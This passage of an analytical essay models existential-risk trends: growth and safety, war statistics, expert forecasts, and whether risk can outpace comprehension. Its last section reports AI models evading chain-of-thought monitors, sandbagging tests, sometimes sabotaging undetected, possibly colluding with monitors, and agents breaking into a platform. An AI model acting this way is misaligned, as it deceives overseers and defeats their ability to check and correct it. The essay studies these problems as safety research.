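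Trammell and Aschenbrenner state two qualifications to that result. It holds only if protective technologies speed up along with the dangerous ones. And this first model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so using it to justify faster growth would mean acting on "blind hope".

Their second model tries to supply a reason, which is that richer societies will pay more for safety. A planner chooses what fraction, x, of possible output to consume, and gives up the rest to reduce risk. Consumption is A·x, and the hazard is proportional to

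A^α · x^β

where α and β are positive constants and β is larger than both α and 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same fraction, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level instead, x halves, and the hazard falls by half (2 × ¼). So they can have more safety without giving up anything they already enjoy.

When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and accept risky technologies. As they get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. If this change is strong enough, the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them find in pollution. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, found the same shape in an earlier model, in which faster growth raises risk at first but improves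 the chance of long-run survival. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

Much of this depends on β being larger than α. If α were larger, people who kept their consumption constant would face a growing hazard, and staying safe would mean getting poorer as technology improved. Nobody has measured either constant. The model also assumes that one planner controls the whole world's choices, and rivals may behave differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build human-level AI and finds that beyond a certain market size, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but it raises the risk of disaster on one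 side of that cutoff and lowers it on the other, so even within AI, faster progress doesn't always mean greater danger.

Thorstad, who criticised Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, also doubts that the rate of existential risk will fall. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that it is hard to hold both that existential risk is very high, at about 20% a century, and that reducing it has enormous value. At a constant 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and can expect to survive about four, so there isn't much future to save. Holding both views requires the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that the period of high risk would have to last fewer than 50 centuries, and that risk would then have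 to stay below 1% a century.

Thorstad finds the arguments for this hypothesis weak. He objects that Aschenbrenner's early model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers that most worry people, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner responded by making the hazard depend directly on technology, and they think the new model escapes the criticism. It does answer that point, but the fall in risk still depends on wealthy people choosing safety and being able to buy it.

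Thorstad's doubts don't support the 2009 argument either. If the hazard doesn't fall, it could just as well stay level as rise. Even a constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually, so pessimism about the very long run is no reason to believe in an accelerating trend.

### Warheads, wars and AI incidents

Nuclear weapons are the oldest existential risk from technology, and people have counted them fairly well. The number of warheads rose from a handful in 1945 to a Cold War peak of about 70,000, according to Bostrom, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Extrapolating from the first 20 years would have missed the fall. The weapons became easier to build over the same period, so the fall was due to governments and treaties.

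But the number of warheads is a poor measure of the hazard. The Cuban missile crisis came more than 20 years before that number peaked, when the world had less than half as many warheads as at the peak. The size of the arsenals probably affects how bad a nuclear war would be more than how likely it is. And the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from one to nine, so counting states instead of warheads would suggest that the danger has grown.

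Wars have a longer record. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945 is a real change or could be chance. Of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, it classes the largest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Ten of these large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years.

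In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) simulated many histories in which the odds of a large war never change. Each kept the real starting dates of the wars and drew their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939. He estimated that, with one large war every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become convincing evidence of change. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

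This doesn't show that the risk of war has stayed the same. Clauset says that large wars are too rare for any test to have much power, and that his result rules out only a dramatic change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at the full range of war sizes instead of only the extremes and found a likely change for the better around 1950. A reply to Clauset (abstract in Human Progress' *A New Entry in the Decline of War Debate*) divides battle deaths by world population, which also makes a change look more likely. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. For existential risk, though, the share of humanity that dies seems more relevant than the number.

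The record is even less informative about wars much larger than any in the data. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset discusses how long a war with a billion battle deaths would take to occur if the pattern of wars stayed the same. His model gives a median of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 5% chance of more than about 11,000. He warns against using these numbers as predictions.

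If it takes more than a century to confirm that large wars have become half as frequent, the record of existential catastrophes will help much less, because it has no entries. The chance of surviving 50 years is 90% with a hazard of 0.2% a year and 82% with a hazard of 0.4%, so 50 safe years are only about 10% more likely under the lower hazard. Bostrom adds in *Existential Risks* that nobody would be around to record a failure to survive. Survivors will always find that their species has survived, even if most species like theirs did not.

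AI incidents are common enough to count. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before. The total depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. If use had tripled that year and reporting hadn't changed, harm per use would have fallen by almost half. The count could also rise without any change in harm if more journalists looked for AI stories.

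Dividing the number of AI incidents by the amount of use isn't enough, because total danger can grow even as each use becomes safer. The total number of incidents is also a poor measure, because most recorded incidents, such as fake images and faulty facial recognition, couldn't threaten humanity however many there were. A better indicator would count a narrower class of events under a fixed definition, such as AI systems escaping their developers' controls. It would also record how many systems were checked for these events, and in how many tests.

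### How far the estimates diverge

Since the records can't provide a hazard rate, most published figures for existential risk come from asking people. At an Oxford conference in 2008, the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by the same date. Thorstad bases his figure of about 20% a century on these two estimates.

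In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together specialists in existential risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but the gap hardly narrowed.

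Converting these figures into average hazards makes them easier to compare. The table also includes the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk during a rapid 18-month takeoff, which Gan uses in his model. That figure applies only if such a takeoff happens.

| Estimate | Probability | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 6% | 0.08% |
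| Oxford conference, extinction by 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 17% | 0.23% |
| AI Futures Project, takeoff at full speed | 75% in 18 months | 92% |

The estimates for the period to 2100 differ by a factor of about 18. If the hazard doubled every 10 years, it would take more than 40 years to grow by that much, so the disagreement about today's level is as large as four decades of the trend that the 2009 argument describes. The median survey estimate fell from 19% in 2008 to 6% or 1% in 2022, but the surveys had different respondents, so these figures don't show how the risk changed.

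Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control the AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions, and the doubled figure suggests that many of them had no firm estimate.

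The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. A forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about a very rare event.

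The usual reply is that governments have to act without good numbers, and that doing nothing also assumes something about the risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%. That is a fair argument for paying attention and funding research, because those decisions would be the same at 1% and at 20%. It is a weaker argument for policies whose cost or design depends on the exact figure.

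Gan examines a policy of that kind, which the AI Futures Project has suggested. It would limit the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would create a total risk of 26%. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system would have a hazard 57 times the limit if safety research made no progress, so the research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the speed he assumes, that would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power. Development may take at most 30 months, or a rival could catch up. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34 months, and no company could meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline.

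Other rules don't require an estimate of the hazard. In another example from the AI Futures Project's proposals, a government could require companies to use at least 25% of their computing power for safety research. Inspectors could check this by monitoring how companies use their chips, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction could still agree on whether a company had complied. But the remaining risk would depend on how much protection the research provides, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

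## Whether risk can outpace human comprehension

In the last step of the 2009 post's argument, risks come to be created faster than people can comprehend, mitigate and control them. This can happen without either rate becoming infinite.

### The crossing formula

Suppose that risk creation starts at R and grows at rate r, while comprehension starts at C and grows at rate c. They are equal when

R·e^(rt) = C·e^(ct), so t = ln(C/R)/(r − c)

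The table gives the years until the crossing if risk creation grows at 7% a year.

| Growth of comprehension | C is 10 times R | C is 100 times R | C is 1,000 times R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 77 | 154 | 230 |
| 5% | 115 | 230 | 345 |
| 6% | 230 | 461 | 691 |
| 7% | never | never | never |

With a starting ratio of 100 and comprehension growing at 4%, risk creation is about 46,000 times its original level when the curves cross, and comprehension is about 460 times its original level. Both values are large but finite, so the crossing is not a singularity.

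The crossing date is very sensitive to the gap between the growth rates. A forecaster who starts from a ratio of 100 and estimates the gap at one percentage point, give or take one, can't tell whether the crossing is 230 years away or will never happen. A mistake about the starting ratio matters less, since it only shifts the date by a fixed number of years.

The formula also gives how long a one-off effort, such as hiring ten times as many people to study dangerous technologies, would delay the crossing. The delay is 77 years if risk creation keeps growing three percentage points faster than comprehension, but only three and a half years if risk creation doubles every year and comprehension still grows at 4%.

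### Finding a common unit

R and C have to be in the same unit, but the post gives none. Counting risks won't work, because lists of risks have no fixed units. Expert-years might be a better choice. R would then be the work needed to understand the dangers that appear in a year, and C would be the work that qualified people can do in that year.

Measured in expert-years, the crossing looks rather undramatic. Suppose the work that new dangers require and the work experts can do both stand at 1,000 expert-years a year when they cross, then grow at 7% and 4% a year respectively. After ten years, the unfinished work would total about 2,200 expert-years, which the experts of that time could clear in about 18 months if no new dangers appeared. That could still be too slow if one of the neglected dangers were urgent, but the crossing date itself wouldn't mark any sudden change.

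But nobody can estimate how many expert-years of work a danger needs before noticing it, so the most worrying dangers would count as zero. Another option is to compare how much new technology adds to the hazard rate each year with how much protective work removes. That is closer to what matters for survival, but it measures control rather than comprehension.

### Whose comprehension

The post defines a technological singularity by the capacity of "any human", which suggests an individual, and an existential risk singularity by "our human capacity", which could mean humanity as a whole. This difference greatly affects when a singularity would occur.

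If comprehension requires one person to understand everything about a technology, then technology outpaced it long ago. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives the example of the microprocessor, drawing on a history of its invention. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. The engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so it took all three of them to build it.

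A group's understanding can therefore keep growing after its members have reached their individual limits, provided the right people find each other and trust each other's work. Tools extend it further. A physicist with a computer can predict the behaviour of systems whose equations nobody could solve by hand. But the physicist then has to understand the program well enough to know when it is wrong, which is harder when the tool is an AI system.

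### Comprehension without control, and control without comprehension

Mitigation and control often don't rise and fall with comprehension, but the post adds the three together as if they did. Smallpox vaccination began in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. The Royal Navy started issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, and scurvy largely disappeared from its ships, although nobody identified vitamin C until the 1930s.

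The navy's later experience shows the danger of relying on a remedy nobody understands. In the 1860s it switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened most voyages, so few people noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76.

Nuclear weapons are the opposite case. Physicists have known how they work since the 1940s, but *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a LessWrong post, describes them as subject to "no meaningful global control". That slightly overstates the problem, since governments have dismantled many warheads under treaties, but the remaining danger doesn't come from a failure to understand the physics.

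People's understanding of a technology can grow while their control over it shrinks. *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, argued that people can't predict a technology's social effects while it is new, and that by the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as calling this the "dilemma of control". If he is right, there may never be a time when people have enough of both understanding and control. A technology that improved slowly could cause the same trouble if it spread before its harms became obvious.

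### Publications and specialists

Scientific papers are the easiest thing to count on the side of comprehension. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases and found that the number of publications has grown by 4.10% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. A single rate doesn't describe the whole period very well. Their best models divide it into four or five segments with different growth rates, which they link to events such as industrialisation.

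Two of the same researchers had reached a very different figure in an earlier study, also called *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014). They counted the older works that later papers cite, and found growth of 8 to 9% a year from the interwar years to 2012. Forgetting may explain part of the difference. Scientists cite recent work more than old work, so a count of citations exaggerates growth, much as a list of historical milestones does.

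If r is 7% and C starts at 100 times R, then R overtakes C in about 150 years at the newer figure's rate, and never does at the older one's. Neither figure really measures c, because a paper can be wrong, repeat an earlier one or go unread, and a bigger literature is harder for any one person to follow. Some papers also describe new dangers or make them possible, so the same paper could count towards both R and C.

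In Jones's model of innovation, someone who covers a share b of a field of depth D has to learn an amount b × D. If people can learn only a fixed amount, each time D doubles they cover half as much of the field, and it takes twice as many specialists to cover it all. Jones called this the burden of knowledge and tested it on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999.

| Measure | Change over time |
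|---|---|
| Average number of inventors on a patent | from 1.73 to 2.33, up 35% |
| Age at first invention | up 0.66 years a decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field between patents | down about 6% a decade |

Fields that built on more previous patents also had larger teams and more specialised inventors. But in nearly every field, people made their first invention at about 29. Jones's explanation is that people won't enter a field that takes years longer to learn unless it pays more, so in fields with more to learn they specialise instead of studying for longer. The ages are the weakest part of the data, because he could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those weren't a random sample.

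A comment on the LessWrong essay *Against the burden of knowledge* objects that new theories don't always lighten the burden by letting students skip the old ones. Students still learn Newton's mechanics, for example, because it is such a good approximation. Anyone developing a new theory also has to master the current one to explain why the new one is better.

The trends in Jones's data don't give a value for c either. Average team size grew by about 1.2% a year, but while a larger team suggests that each member knows a smaller share, it also lets people understand more together. The trends still look like a problem for existential risk, since a danger that spans several fields may fall outside everyone's specialty.

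### The pacing problem

People who say that control is falling behind technology usually mean the law. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI, whose capabilities improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the drafters expected.

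However, a lag is not the same as a crossing. Suppose a law takes two years to draft and pass, and AI's time horizon doubles every 129 days. When the law comes into force, the horizon will be about 50 times as long as when drafting began. That is a serious problem, but each later law that takes two years will be out of date by the same factor. Laws will fall further behind in proportion only if legislators get slower or the doubling time shrinks.

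Actual lags are hard to measure. *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* found almost no systematic data, and the lags in its cases depend on the starting date chosen. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, apparently became possible in 1998 and took off in about 2005. It became controversial in May 2010, when the US stock market briefly crashed. About five weeks later, the US financial regulator published new rules requiring a pause in trading when certain shares moved by 10% within five minutes. The lag was therefore about twelve years from when the technology became possible, five years from when it took off, or five weeks from the crash. The post doesn't regard the rules, which were a limited pilot scheme, as significant regulation, and on that view the lag hadn't ended by 2013.

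Aviation is a clearer case. According to a comment on the same post, the United States took 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to pass a federal air safety law, and Britain took 17. The post concludes that an AI takeoff lasting five years or more could happen without any meaningful political control. That is plausible, but a few cases can't show whether lags are getting longer.

Bennett Moses (2003) objects in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who claim law can't keep up with technology rarely define "keeping up". Most new technology needs no new law, since killing someone with a new device is still murder. Where old rules don't fit, courts can often adjust them. English law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land up to the heavens. In 1815 a judge declined to apply that principle strictly, because it would have made balloonists trespassers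 on every field they crossed. Counting the technologies that have no law of their own would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between law and technology.

Faster lawmaking isn't always better. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that fear of new technology has repeatedly produced brittle rules that protect established companies and discourage experiments. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, called regulatory lag "not universally true" because laws can set out values that any new technology has to respect. These are good reasons not to measure control by the number of new laws, but they apply better to everyday harms than to a catastrophe that leaves no time for correction.

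Researchers have started to suggest better measures. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, proposes recording how long problems take to reach the authorities and how long institutions take to respond. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* suggests tracking outcomes, such as the number of incidents per hour of use. Both are still proposals, so there is no data series to extrapolate.

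### Is AI getting harder to understand?

The best recent evidence on AI is about "chains of thought", the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Developers use other AI systems to monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

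In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Control may have improved while human comprehension got worse. But if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the improvement may only mean that Astra reveals less there.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what three leading developers have published on the subject. Monitoring of this kind works only if five conditions hold:

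- the model has to write out its reasoning for difficult tasks
- people have to be able to read the text
- the text has to reflect how the model actually reached its answer
- the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour
- reading the text has to reveal more than watching the model's actions would

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported signs of trouble in monitoring their models' reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but still finds its reasoning legible. After accounting for text length, Argon has no more control over its chain of thought than an older Gemini model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more of this control than an earlier model, but its internal tests suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common in its more powerful models.

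Part of the decline may come from a design change. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, Astra is a "looped" model, which runs information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning before it produces any text. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts told Fortune that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

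Existing tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. METR's tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably, and each time the models' time horizon doubles, so does the time people need to attempt a new task of that length. This is a measurable rate, but it only describes how much more human time one method of testing requires.

But researchers are learning to look inside the models. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team traced some of the steps by which a Claude model wrote a rhyming couplet, and found that it picked the rhyme before writing the line leading up to it. The team also found that the model's explanation of how it added two numbers didn't match its internal calculation, which no one could have learned from its text alone. But the method captured only part of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

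AI can take over some of that work. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for weaknesses in Astra, and its AI monitors check all of the public model's activity that involves tools, which is far more than people could read. This kind of comprehension grows with computing power rather than the number of experts, but it depends on the monitors being reliable. Davies and Bearman warn that a monitor might collude with the model it is watching, or accept the model's biased reasoning without colluding.

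OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the system wasn't running. Better comprehension wouldn't have prevented this failure of control.

If AI contributes to both sides, r and c are no longer independent. Suppose that AI capability grows at rate g, risk creation rises as capability to the power p, and comprehension as capability to the power q. Then r = p·g and c = q·g, and the crossing comes after

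t = ln(C/R)/((p − q)·g)

With a starting ratio of 100, p at 1 and q at 0.8, the crossing is 329 years away if g is 7% and 33 years away if g is 70%. But if q is at least as large as p, the crossing never happens, however fast AI improves.

Nobody has measured p or q. For chain-of-thought monitoring, q could even be negative, since Astra was more capable than Sol but harder to read. But this evidence suggests only a possibility, because it compares two models from one company, and a single design change could have caused the whole drop. Davies and Bearman found that the three companies use different tests and that no standard measure exists, so the other developers' results can't be used to extend the comparison into a trend.
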